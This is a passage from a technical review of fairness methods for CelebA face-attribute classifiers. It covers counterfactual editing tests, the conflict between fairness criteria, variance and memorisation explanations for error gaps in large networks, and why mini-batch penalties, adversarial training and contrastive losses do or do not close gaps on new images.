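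The gap fell from 47.10 points to 13.23, far more than chance could explain. The size of the gap depended heavily on the choice of teacher. It was 34.49 points with a consistency-trained teacher, which relies more on hair length.

Accuracy fell from 95.53% to 93.08%, or about 490 extra mistakes on the official test set. Much of that drop looks avoidable. With $\mu$ at 0.1 instead of 7, accuracy was 94.13%, the flip rate was 3.03% and the gap was 14.45 points.

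The gap can also shrink through levelling down, where the network gets worse at finding blond women, and the results tables don't give the true positive rates for women and men needed to check for this. There is some evidence against levelling down, because accuracy rose from 77.22% to 90.08% on the edited faces, many of which show blond men made from blond women. A network that had only become worse at finding blond women would not have improved on those faces.

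Distillation's lead over simpler methods is modest. Matching the two groups' features and adding edited copies gave nearly the same gap with slightly better accuracy. Reweighting, which used no edited images, halved both the gap and the flip rate and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On CelebA, all five methods aimed at group fairness lowered the flip rate, three of them by about 40% or more. Jung and colleagues conclude that such methods barely affect the flip rate, which is true of their smile classifiers but not of the CelebA results.

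The flip rates are too imprecise for a close ranking. On 230 pairs, 2.53% is about six changed answers and 4.44% is about ten. Some of these changes may also be correct. The second group of annotators found that the editor had altered hair colour or smiling in about 4% of checks, and a classifier should change its answer about blond hair when the edit turns blond hair brown.

### What else the editor changes

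Human filtering removes bad edits, but it can't restore a feature that the editor nearly always changes. InstructPix2Pix tends to remove make-up when it makes a woman look like a man. Rejecting those pairs would have excluded many of the women, so Jung and colleagues permitted changes in make-up, although they do not consider it a sex characteristic. Some of the 10.26% may therefore be due to changes in make-up.

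*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another such editor. When it makes a woman male, it removes her make-up but keeps her long hair, because CelebA has enough long-haired men for the editor to treat long hair as compatible with being male. When asked to give women beards, it mostly leaves the picture unchanged. The correlations in the editor's training data therefore help determine what the experiment holds fixed, even though the experiment is meant to control for those same correlations. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a generator that sets a face's sex while giving hair colour the same distribution as in the whole population, but it can correct only for attributes that have been labelled.

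Newer editors have not solved the problem. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three recent editors 84 portraits and instructions such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but 62% to 71% of the results had lighter skin. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. These percentages are based on ratings by two vision-language models, and human raters saw a smaller shift in the same direction. If an editor lightens some groups' skin more than others', using it to change the sex of those faces also changes their skin colour.

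Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the face in 48 workplace photographs, making ten versions of each that differ in race and gender. They asked five vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 to guess or recommend salaries, among other tasks. In the multiple-choice salary task, the models put men in higher brackets than women, although the clothes, pose and room were the same. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a group's answers were closer to the overall pattern with the edited faces than with a set of uncontrolled photographs in 11 of 14 comparisons, so context probably accounts for part of the difference seen in ordinary pictures. The editing still made small changes to hair, collars and expressions, and Chen and colleagues do not present the results as a strict causal breakdown.

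### Whether sex can change with all else equal

Even with a flawless image editor, researchers would have to decide which features belong to sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the usual causal models are wrong to represent sex as a standalone trait that causes other things, each of which a researcher can hold fixed separately. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. Holding them all fixed while "changing sex" removes much of what gives the category its meaning, and with it the reason sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that it may often be impossible to manipulate social categories such as race and gender in this way.

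Hair length illustrates the difficulty. Jung and colleagues do not count it as part of sex, because beards and jawlines do not cause it. But people wear their hair longer or shorter partly because they are women or men, so a social understanding of sex would include hair length. An editor built on that understanding would change the hair as well, and a classifier that relied on hair length would then have a high flip rate. The finding that consistent classifiers can have large gaps thus depends partly on what the researchers counted as part of sex.

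The experiments withstand this objection if researchers describe them more narrowly, as tests of whether a classifier's answer changes when an editor alters a listed set of features, such as the jaw, brow, beard and make-up. That question is well defined, and answering it is useful to someone trying to repair a classifier. But a low flip rate can't establish whether the classifier treats women and men equally.

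## Theory: equal error rates in networks that fit their training data

A large network can label every CelebA training image correctly and still misclassify most of the blond men in the test set. The error gap between women and men then appears only on new images, which makes it hard to remove during training. The theory starts by separating fairness measures that any error-free classifier satisfies from those that a classifier can satisfy only by making errors.

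### Why demographic parity and equalized odds conflict

Let $\pi_a = P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$ be the share of group $a$ that has the target attribute, known as the base rate. Every "yes" from the classifier is either a true positive or a false positive, so

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \mathrm{TPR}_a\,\pi_a + \mathrm{FPR}_a\,(1-\pi_a)$$

Under equalized odds both groups have the same two rates, TPR and FPR. Subtracting the men's equation from the women's then gives

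$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(\pi_0-\pi_1)$$

The left side is the demographic parity gap. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier predicts the attribute equally often for people with and without it, so its predictions are useless for telling them apart. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives the result by the same subtraction, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits it to Barocas and colleagues.

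For a perfect classifier, TPR minus FPR is 1, so the gap between the shares of women and men it labels blond is the full 22.2-point difference between the base rates in the CelebA training set (24.2% for women and 2.0% for men). A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% for both sexes has a gap of 17.3 points.

The conflict with demographic parity arises only when equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, is compatible with demographic parity, but satisfying both on CelebA would give absurd results. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of blond people of either sex and makes no false positives among women. To label the same share of men and women blond, it would have to mislabel 18% of non-blond men, about 12,100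 men in the training set.

With more than two classes there is another exception. If a classifier for blond, brown and black hair can't tell brown from black, and two groups differ only in their proportions of brown and black hair, both conditions can hold even though the base rates differ and the classifier recognises blond hair. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that the conflict remains unless the classifier is blind to the groups' differences in this way. The exception doesn't help with blond hair on CelebA, because the proportion of blond people differs between the sexes.

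### Noise, bias and variance

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so a network that fits its training labels perfectly has no gap in error rates between groups on the training images. Zietlow and colleagues split the gap on new images into three parts to explain it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag had already used this kind of split in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) to study predictions of income, hospital deaths and book ratings.

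For an image $x$, let $y_*(x)$ be the label that such an image most often receives. Let $y_m(x)$ be the majority vote of many networks with the same design, each trained on a fresh training set from the same source.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Noise $N(x)$ | The probability that the recorded label differs from $y_*(x)$ |
| Bias $B(x)$ | 1 if the majority vote differs from $y_*(x)$, otherwise 0 |
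| Variance $V(x)$ | The share of networks that disagree with the majority vote |

Let $q$ be the share of networks that answer $y_*(x)$. An answer counts as an error if it matches $y_*(x)$ and the recorded label doesn't, or the other way round:

$$\mathrm{err}(x) = q\,N(x) + (1-q)\,(1-N(x)) = (2q-1)\,N(x) + (1-q)$$

Where the majority vote equals $y_*(x)$, the last term, $1-q$, is the variance. Where the majority is wrong, it is one minus the variance, because the dissenting networks are then the ones that get it right. Both cases fit into

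$$\mathrm{err}(x) = (2q-1)\,N(x) + B(x) \pm V(x)$$

with a plus sign if the majority vote is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Averaging each term over women ($N_0, B_0, V_0$) and over men ($N_1, B_1, V_1$), with the factor and the sign included, gives the expected gap:

$$E = \big|\,(N_0-N_1) + (B_0-B_1) + (V_0-V_1)\,\big|$$

For the equal-opportunity gap on blond hair, the averages run over blond women and blond men only.

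A simple model trained on tabular data makes similar predictions whichever sample it learns from, so its variance is small. Its errors come mostly from noise and bias, which already appear in the training errors. A constraint that equalises training errors across groups is therefore likely to equalise errors on new people too.

Zietlow and colleagues argue that image classifiers are different. CelebA has one label per image, so it contains no disagreement between labels, and they set the noise to zero. A high-capacity network trained to convergence, meaning until its training loss stops falling, fits those labels almost perfectly, so they set the bias to about zero as well. This leaves

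$$E \approx |V_0 - V_1|$$

On the training images, there is almost no gap for a fairness constraint to correct. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) observed this on CelebA in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They varied the width of a ResNet-18 by giving its first block between 1 and 64 filters. Networks with 11 or more filters in that block could fit the whole training set, and their training gap between blond women and blond men fell to zero.

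Both teams point out that the argument doesn't cover demographic parity. A network that fits every blond-hair label still has a demographic parity gap of 22 points on the training images, so a penalty on that gap stays active. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) proves that a small parity gap in training carries over to new data if the classifier depends only weakly on its training sample and neither group is vanishingly small.

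### Whether the assumptions hold

Zietlow and colleagues did not measure noise, bias or variance. Noise and bias are difficult to measure because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, both are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which researchers usually don't have. The team's experiments also did not follow the assumption about convergence, since the team reported results for each network from the point in training where it did best on held-out data.

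The assumption of zero noise is doubtful for CelebA. Keeping only one label per image hides any disagreement about what the label should be. The audit of duplicate photographs implies that two copies of a picture have conflicting blond-hair labels about 2% of the time. If labelling errors are independent, about 1% of labels differ from the one the picture would usually get, compared with a total error rate of roughly 5% for an ordinary network. The share of such labels could be far higher in a subgroup as small as blond men, so the noise terms for blond women and blond men may differ a lot.

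Training constraints are still ineffective when labels are noisy, because a high-capacity network fits the wrong labels along with the right ones, so the training gap stays close to zero. Noise does, however, undermine the claim that the gap on new images is a difference in variance.

The assumption of zero bias also looks wrong for blond men. With neither noise nor bias, the majority vote would be right on every image, so at most half of the networks could be wrong about any image, and the average error for a subgroup could not exceed 50%. But the ordinary networks of Hooker and colleagues missed 62.7% of blond men. If other training sets of the same kind gave a similar rate, then for at least a quarter of the images labelled as blond men, most networks would have to predict "not blond". Either those labels are unusual or the networks share a systematic error, which more capacity would not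 necessarily fix.

Zietlow and colleagues also describe bias more loosely as training error, and variance as generalisation error, the additional error on new data. Their conclusion is then almost true by definition, since a network without training errors makes all its errors on new images. The difference in definitions matters because they recommend gathering more data for the worse-served group, which reduces variance but may do less about a systematic error.

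Chen, Johansson and Sontag propose a way to estimate how much more data would help. They train on subsets of increasing size $n$ and fit each group's error to a curve of the form

$$\mathrm{err}(n) = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

The constant $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If blond men had a much higher $\delta$ than blond women, more images of the same kind would not close the gap.

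### How a gap can shrink without any improvement

Papers report smaller gaps on new images for many training methods, even though these methods use only training data. One explanation is levelling down, in which a method moves the classifier towards constant or random answers, which satisfy equalized odds perfectly.

Suppose that something in training overrides a random share $s$ of the answers with "not blond". Each group's true positive rate falls to $(1-s)$ times its old value, and so does the gap:

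$$\mathrm{TPR}'_0 - \mathrm{TPR}'_1 = (1-s)\,(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1)$$

Hooker and colleagues' networks classified 80.9% of blond women and 37.3% of blond men as blond. Changing a random half of the answers to "not blond" would lower these rates to about 40% and 19%. The gap would shrink from 43.6 points to 21.8, but the classifier would be worse for both sexes. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some fairness penalties have a similar effect because they add noise to the training updates.

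### Memorising the exceptions

If the errors on blond men are partly systematic, something must cause separately trained networks to make the same mistake. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) suggests that large networks use the correlated feature, here signs of sex, for most images and memorise the exceptions. A network classifies a memorised image correctly because of details peculiar to that image, so memorising it does not help the network classify other blond men.

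They tested the effect of network size on CelebA by widening the layers of a ResNet-10, a small relative of ResNet-18, in steps from width 1 to width 96. In the main experiment, they reweighted the training loss so that each of the four subgroups counted equally. They also tried ordinary training, and training on a balanced subset of 1,387 images per subgroup, 3.4% of the data in total.

| Training | Network | Average test error | Worst-subgroup test error |
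|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Width 1 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Reweighted | Large enough to fit all images | Lower than at width 1 | Over 60% |
| Ordinary | Width 96 | 4.6% | Over 50% |
| Balanced subset | Large enough to fit all images | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The smallest reweighted network had a worst-subgroup error of 12.4% on its training images. As width increased, this error fell to zero, while the worst-subgroup test error more than doubled, rising by more than 34 percentage points. Blond men had the highest test error in the large networks. The test set has only 180 images of them, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

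Greater width raised the worst-subgroup error only under reweighting. With ordinary training, that error was above 50% at every width, and bigger networks were no worse than small ones. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed this on CelebA with deeper and wider networks of several designs in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, larger pre-trained networks did better on the worst subgroup.

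Small networks lack the capacity to memorise their training data, so memorisation can't explain why they also fail on blond men under ordinary training. A simpler reason is that blond men contribute very little to the average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a regression model, relying on a correlated feature can even lower the average error on new data, as long as the correlation stays the same.

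### Why less memorisation can mean more errors

To explain the reweighting result, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with three kinds of input: a noisy indicator of the target, a less noisy indicator of the protected attribute, and a list of $N$ random numbers that is different for every image. The model can memorise an image by adding a multiple of that image's random numbers to its weights. When $N$ is large, the random lists of different images are nearly perpendicular, so this changes that image's score and hardly affects any other.

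Once such a model can fit all its training data, gradient descent converges in direction to the smallest set of weights that does so with a fixed margin:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every image } i$$

(Here $y_i$ is 1 or −1.) Reweighting the images leaves this solution unchanged, because every image must meet the same condition whatever its weight in the loss. Each memorised image adds a roughly fixed amount to $\|w\|^2$. Let $n$ be the number of images, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions to the correlation, and $\sigma^2$ the typical squared length of a random list. For constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the two pure strategies then cost

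$$\|w_{\text{protected}}\|^2 \le c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{target}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

A model that relies on the protected attribute has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that relies on the noisier target feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all images. When exceptions are rare, the model that relies on the protected attribute has smaller weights, so training produces that model. By the theorem, the worst-subgroup error is at least two thirds with enough random numbers, but below one quarter for a reweighted model with no random numbers.

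Simulations with 3,000 data points support the mechanism. The best small model had a worst-subgroup error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. But large models did better than small ones when the researchers replaced the protected-attribute feature with noise or made the exceptions as common as the rest. Increasing width also reduced the worst-subgroup error on the balanced subset of CelebA, which fits this pattern because removing most of the common images makes it easier to rely on hair colour.

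CelebA does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires at least 99.95% of the images to follow the correlation, but only 55% of CelebA's training images show a blond woman or a non-blond man. A network that classified every woman as blond would have to memorise 71,629 exceptions. More plausibly, the network judges women by their hair and treats signs of being male as strong evidence against blond hair, which leaves at most 1,387 exceptions. The theorem also assumes that the target is the noisier feature, which is not obvious for hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the target need not be noisier, and suggest that an accurate rule might instead be more complex than the shortcut. That explanation better fits Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that networks learn sex more easily than most other attributes.

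*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result for a similar linear model with two groups. In some settings, every training rule that fits all the data with a margin produces a classifier that relies on the group-dependent feature, and its error reaches at least 50% when the correlation changes. A two-stage rule that allows training errors succeeds in the same settings. The result covers equalized odds and applies even to rules that use the group labels, but it proves only that such settings exist. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds, by contrast, that in a regression model extra parameters generally help the smaller group or leave its results stable.

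Two studies looked for memorisation inside trained networks. *FairDropout* (2025) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 100 images of blond men and 100 other CelebA images, removing the most important neurons for each image until the prediction changed. Images of blond men needed fewer removals, and removing their neurons lowered worst-subgroup accuracy less than removing those for the other images. This suggests that the neurons were specific to individual images, although a barely correct prediction would also change easily. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) likewise attributes high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on rare subgroups to a small share of neurons.

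Even so, large networks seem to learn more about the rare subgroups than their predictions reflect. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found that the internal features of ordinarily trained networks still separate the four subgroups reasonably well. Retraining only the final layer, or changing the decision threshold for each group, lowered the worst-subgroup error, and larger networks could then do better than smaller ones.

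## Training with fairness penalties and constraints

One direct way to make a classifier fairer is to add the gap between groups, measured during training, to the loss. This works on small tabular datasets but is harder on CelebA. A large network fits its training images so closely that almost no gap in error rates is left to penalise, and a batch contains too few images of a rare subgroup, such as blond men, to measure the gap.

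### From a table to a mini-batch

On a small tabular dataset, a program can count each group's true positives over every row and then adjust the model. Counting over CelebA's 162,770 training photographs before every training step would be far too slow. Gradient descent also can't use the count directly, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no predictions, so the count's derivative is zero.

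The usual fix is to replace each yes or no with the predicted probability $p_i$ and to average over the current batch $B$:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a(B) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B:\, y_i=1,\, a_i=a} p_i}{\text{number of such images in } B}$$

If a batch contains three blond men with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the count gives a true positive rate of 67% and the soft version gives 60%. Only the soft version changes smoothly with the weights. The batch loss is then

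$$L(B) = \text{mean cross-entropy} + \lambda\,\big|\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_0(B) - \widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_1(B)\big|$$

and training proceeds as before:

```
for each training step:
    draw a batch of images x with target labels y and groups a
    p = sigmoid(network(x))
    loss = mean cross-entropy of p against y
    if the batch has images with y = 1 from both groups:
        tpr0 = mean of p where y = 1 and a = 0
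        tpr1 = mean of p where y = 1 and a = 1
        loss = loss + lambda * |tpr0 - tpr1|
    compute the gradient of the loss for every weight
    move every weight a small step against its gradient
```

For equalized odds, the program adds the same term for images with $y=0$. For demographic parity, it averages over all images in each group, regardless of $y$. The program needs the group labels only during training, so the trained classifier takes only a photograph as input.

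### Too few blond men in a batch

A random batch of 128 has about 54 men and 74 women, enough for a rough estimate of the demographic parity gap. The equal-opportunity gap on blond hair is harder to estimate because it uses only the blond people in the batch, on average about 18 women and one man. A third of batches have no blond men, which leaves the gap undefined, and another 37% have exactly one, so the true positive rate for blond men is computed from a single photograph.

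The noise also biases the estimate. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of blond people of either sex, so its true gap is zero. In a batch with one blond man, the measured rate for men is either 100% or 0%, so the measured gap is 20 points four times out of five and 80 points otherwise. The average is 32 points, so the penalty still penalizes a classifier that is already fair. A batch would need about 2,900 images to contain 25 blond men, and even then the standard error on their true positive rate could be 10 points.

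The penalty also gives the lone blond man a very large weight. With $\lambda=1$ and a predicted probability of 0.3, the penalty's gradient with respect to his score is 38 times as large as the cross-entropy's. At a probability of 0.01 the two gradients are nearly equal, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the cross-entropy, for the blond men whom the network most confidently misclassifies.

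One remedy is to balance the batches, for example by drawing 32 images from each of the four subgroups, so that the gap is always defined. Over the 1,272 steps of one pass, however, each image of a blond man appears about 29 times, while only 57% of the images of non-blond women appear at all. The network therefore has many more chances to memorise the blond men. Balancing also trains the network for a population in which half of people are blond, unless the program reweights the ordinary loss or computes it on a separate random batch, which takes extra computation.

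Another remedy is to keep a running average of each group's rate. The last 100 batches contain about 109 blond men, which brings the standard error of their rate below 5 percentage points. But the old values come from earlier versions of the network, and the gradient can only pass through the current batch. The program can use the average to identify which group is behind, but a batch without blond men still can't improve the network's performance on them.

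A Lagrange multiplier addresses a different difficulty, the choice of $\lambda$. The researcher sets a tolerated gap $\delta$, and the program raises $\lambda$ while the measured gap exceeds it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{gap} - \delta)\big)$$

With a gap of 45 points, a tolerance of 5 and $\eta = 0.05$, the multiplier grows by 0.02 per step and reaches 2 after 100 steps. The drawbacks are a second learning rate to tune and a new sensitivity to bias in the estimate, since a measured gap of 32 points would drive up the multiplier even if the classifier were perfectly fair. Using one multiplier for each direction of the gap reduces this problem, because errors of opposite sign then largely cancel. Neither version helps once the network has fitted its training images, because the gap on those images is then zero and the multiplier falls from 2 back to 0 in 800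 steps.

### Penalties for a common attribute

Smiling avoids the shortage, since roughly one CelebA image in six shows a smiling man. Hänel, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors*, used it to test penalties estimated on mini-batches. They first trained a small convolutional network in the ordinary way and then continued with a penalty added. Their squared equalized-odds penalty compares each group's rates with everybody's:

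$$L_{\mathrm{EO}} = \sum_{\hat y,\, y,\, a} \big[P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid Y=y, A=a) - P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid Y=y)\big]^2$$

The penalties tested included a squared equalized-odds penalty, a version based on mutual information, two matching penalties for demographic parity, and one that equalises the overlap between predicted and true labels. Accuracy stayed at about 90% and nearly all the fairness scores improved. The squared equalized-odds penalty gave the best scores overall when "Male" was the protected attribute.

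The paper also describes a loophole. A network can shrink a soft gap by moving all its probabilities towards one half:

$$p' = \alpha\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the average predicted probability for smiling people is 90% for women and 80% for men. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the averages become 58% and 56%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 2, but every prediction at the usual 50% threshold stays the same.

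The CelebA scores suggest that the networks reduced the penalty by moving their predicted probabilities toward one half. With the mutual-information version of the equalized-odds penalty, the published losses correspond to gaps of at most about 1.5 points in true and false positive rates and a demographic parity gap of about 3 points, all computed from probabilities rather than final answers. But women in CelebA have the "Smiling" label about 14 points more often than men, so a classifier that is about 90% accurate and nearly satisfies equalized odds has to answer "smiling" about 11 points more often for women. The demographic parity gap can be as small as 3 points only if the probabilities are close to one half. The improved scores therefore don't establish that the final answers became more equal.

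$\lambda$ was also hard to choose. Hänel and colleagues recommend starting small and increasing it until accuracy drops. In 60 trials on UTKFace, another face dataset, larger values made age predictions fairer across ethnic groups but less accurate. Between the sexes, where the starting gap was small, larger values lowered both accuracy and fairness.

### Removing sex from the features

Adversarial training leaves the gap alone and tries to remove the information that allows one. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict sex from the network's internal features, while the main network learns features that defeat it:

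$$\min_{\text{features, target head}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \big(L_{\text{target}} - \lambda L_{\text{sex}}\big)$$

Programmers often implement adversarial training with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. As the adversary learns to predict sex from the features, the layers before the reversal layer learn to produce features that make this prediction harder.

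Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, object that this also discards useful evidence, because much of what predicts the target is correlated with sex. Their alternative, FD-VAE, sorts the features into a block for the target, a block for sex and a block for what the two share. It drops the sex block and uses an adversary to clean the shared one. They tested both approaches on "Attractive":

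| | No fairness method | Adversarial training | FD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled attractive, correct | 81.5% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| Men labelled attractive, correct | 54.3% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| Women not labelled attractive, correct | 47.5% | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| Men not labelled attractive, correct | 77.8% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.6% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

The equal-opportunity gap fell from 27 points to 8 with adversarial training and to 1 with FD-VAE. It narrowed at least partly because both classifiers correctly identified more of the men labelled attractive. But they also wrongly classified many more men as attractive, and overall accuracy fell by about six points. All three classifiers are weak compared with ordinary networks, which reach about 80% accuracy on this attribute.

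Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, raise a more basic objection to removing sex from the features. If the features contain no information about sex, no classifier built on them can predict the target more often for one sex, because its predictions would then contain that information. Complete removal therefore enforces demographic parity. When the target is more common in one sex, a useful classifier cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Adversarial training can lower the equalized-odds gap on "Attractive" only because it removes the information incompletely or the classifier is weak.

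An adversary was also tested on face recognition, in which a network turns each photograph into features and a program finds the closest match among photographs of known people. The adversary's accuracy at predicting sex from the features fell from 97% to chance. When training pushed men's features to look female, the gap in recognition accuracy between men and women shrank from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Pushing women's features to look male widened the gap to 8.4 points.

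### Contrastive training

Contrastive training learns features by comparing images. For each image, called the anchor, the loss is lower when its features are close to those of images with the same target label and far from those of images with the other label. A small classifier then learns to predict the target label from the trained features.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, explain why the standard version of this loss learns sex as well as the target. Take a woman labelled attractive as the anchor. Most of the people without that label are men, so making men's features look different lowers the loss even if it has nothing to do with attractiveness. Their remedy, FSCL, compares her only with women who lack the label. Let $z_i$ be the features of anchor $i$, $P(i)$ the images with the same target label, and $N(i)$ the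 images with the other target label but the same sex:

$$L_{\mathrm{FSCL}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates close images from distant ones. Information about sex no longer helps distinguish the anchor from the images in $N(i)$. It even hurts when $j$ is an attractive man, because the loss is lower when his features are closer to the anchor's than those of the women in $N(i)$ are.

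A second version, FSCL+, gives each subgroup in the batch the same total weight. The table shows the equalized-odds gap between women and men (the mean of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, in percentage points), followed by accuracy. Park and colleagues averaged both measures over three runs of a ResNet-18.

| Training method | Attractive | Big Nose | Bags Under Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
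| Ordinary | 27.8 / 79.6% | 17.6 / 84.0% | 15.0 / 83.9% |
| Gradient reversal | 24.9 / 77.2% | 14.0 / 82.5% | 6.7 / 81.9% |
| Standard contrastive | 30.5 / 80.5% | 20.7 / 84.6% | 20.8 / 84.3% |
| FSCL | 11.5 / 79.1% | 7.0 / 82.1% | 3.8 / 82.7% |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1% | 4.7 / 82.9% | 3.0 / 83.4% |

FSCL+ removed about three quarters of the gap on each target and lowered accuracy by about one point or less. The result for bags under the eyes is the most convincing, because labellers seem to have judged "Attractive" by a different standard for each sex and marked "Big Nose" inconsistently.

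Unlike a penalty on error rates, this loss does not fall to zero when the network classifies every training image correctly, which may be why its effect carries over to new photographs. It is also defined for a batch with only one blond man, because training uses two crops of each photograph and the second crop serves as a match. In such a batch, the equal weights of FSCL+ would give that man as much influence as about 56 non-blond women. Park and colleagues did not test blond hair, and they left out the targets most strongly correlated with sex.

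The method needs sex labels for only some of the images. When half of the images had sex labels and a classifier predicted the rest, the gap on "Attractive" was 12.8 points. When only 5% had labels, the gap was 18.8 points, still well below the gap with ordinary training.

### Equality that does not reach new images

Cherepanova and colleagues made the best-known case against penalties in deep networks. On CelebA they added the absolute difference between men's and women's average losses to a face-recognition network. They trained it on 9,177 people and tested it on 1,000 others. In training, the network had to name the person, while in the test it had to match photographs. The results for a ResNet-18 were:

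| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, men / women | Test accuracy, men / women | Test gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% / 94.7% | 93.2% / 88.6% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 79.7% / 80.2% | 93.4% / 89.1% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 32.8% / 34.1% | 90.9% / 86.9% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0% / 0% | 7.1% / 5.9% | 1.2 |

The penalty equalised accuracy across groups on the training set, but it barely changed the gap on the test set until it made the network unusable. Memorisation can't fully explain this, because a network with 80% training accuracy still makes plenty of errors that the penalty could equalise.

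In another experiment, a ResNet-152 had to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin than men's. The gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of the training celebrities, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on new people. Computing the loss penalty on held-out photographs did not help either. With a penalty weight of 1, the ResNet-18's test gap rose from 4.8 points to 6.0.

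The same paper reports that penalties failed on chest X-rays, but this evidence is weaker. The network was trained to detect five conditions, and the team compared its AUC between the sexes. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random patient with the condition above one without it. The average gap in AUC was 0.002 in training. On the test set, which has only 234 images, it was 0.047 without a penalty, 0.087 with an equalized-odds penalty and 0.028 with an equal-loss penalty. On the validation set of about 44,700 images, the gap was 0.007 without a penalty and between 0.005 and 0.011 with one, so there was hardly any gap to close. The equal-loss penalty also widened the differences between age groups for one condition, lung consolidation.

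Veldanda and colleagues tested MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow toolkit, on CelebA's blond-hair task, which is closer to most fairness studies. MinDiff penalises a statistical distance between the network's outputs for blond women and for blond men. They applied it to their ResNet-18 networks of different widths. Only the networks with 11 or more filters in the first block can fit all the training images. The table gives averages over ten runs.

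| Filters in first block | Gap, no penalty | Gap, $\lambda=1.5$ | Error, no penalty | Error, $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The penalty clearly helped only the smallest network, which still had a gap of 37 points. In wide networks, the training gap reached zero after about 20,000 steps, so the penalty fell to zero too.

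Stopping the network from fitting its training images can keep the penalty active. Flooding, for example, replaces the ordinary loss $L$ with $|L-b|+b$, so training pushes the loss back up when it drops below the flood level $b$. To compare the variants, Veldanda and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each sex to keep the gap to at most 10 points, then measured the resulting error. The widest network's error was 5.8% with ordinary training, 6.1% with MinDiff alone and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either flooding or early stopping. Using separate thresholds requires knowing each person's sex when the classifier is in use, which the penalty itself does not require.

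The results table has no run with flooding or early stopping alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from MinDiff. But the penalty seems to have contributed, because with early stopping the error fell from 5.5% to 4.7% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

### Constraining only the last layer

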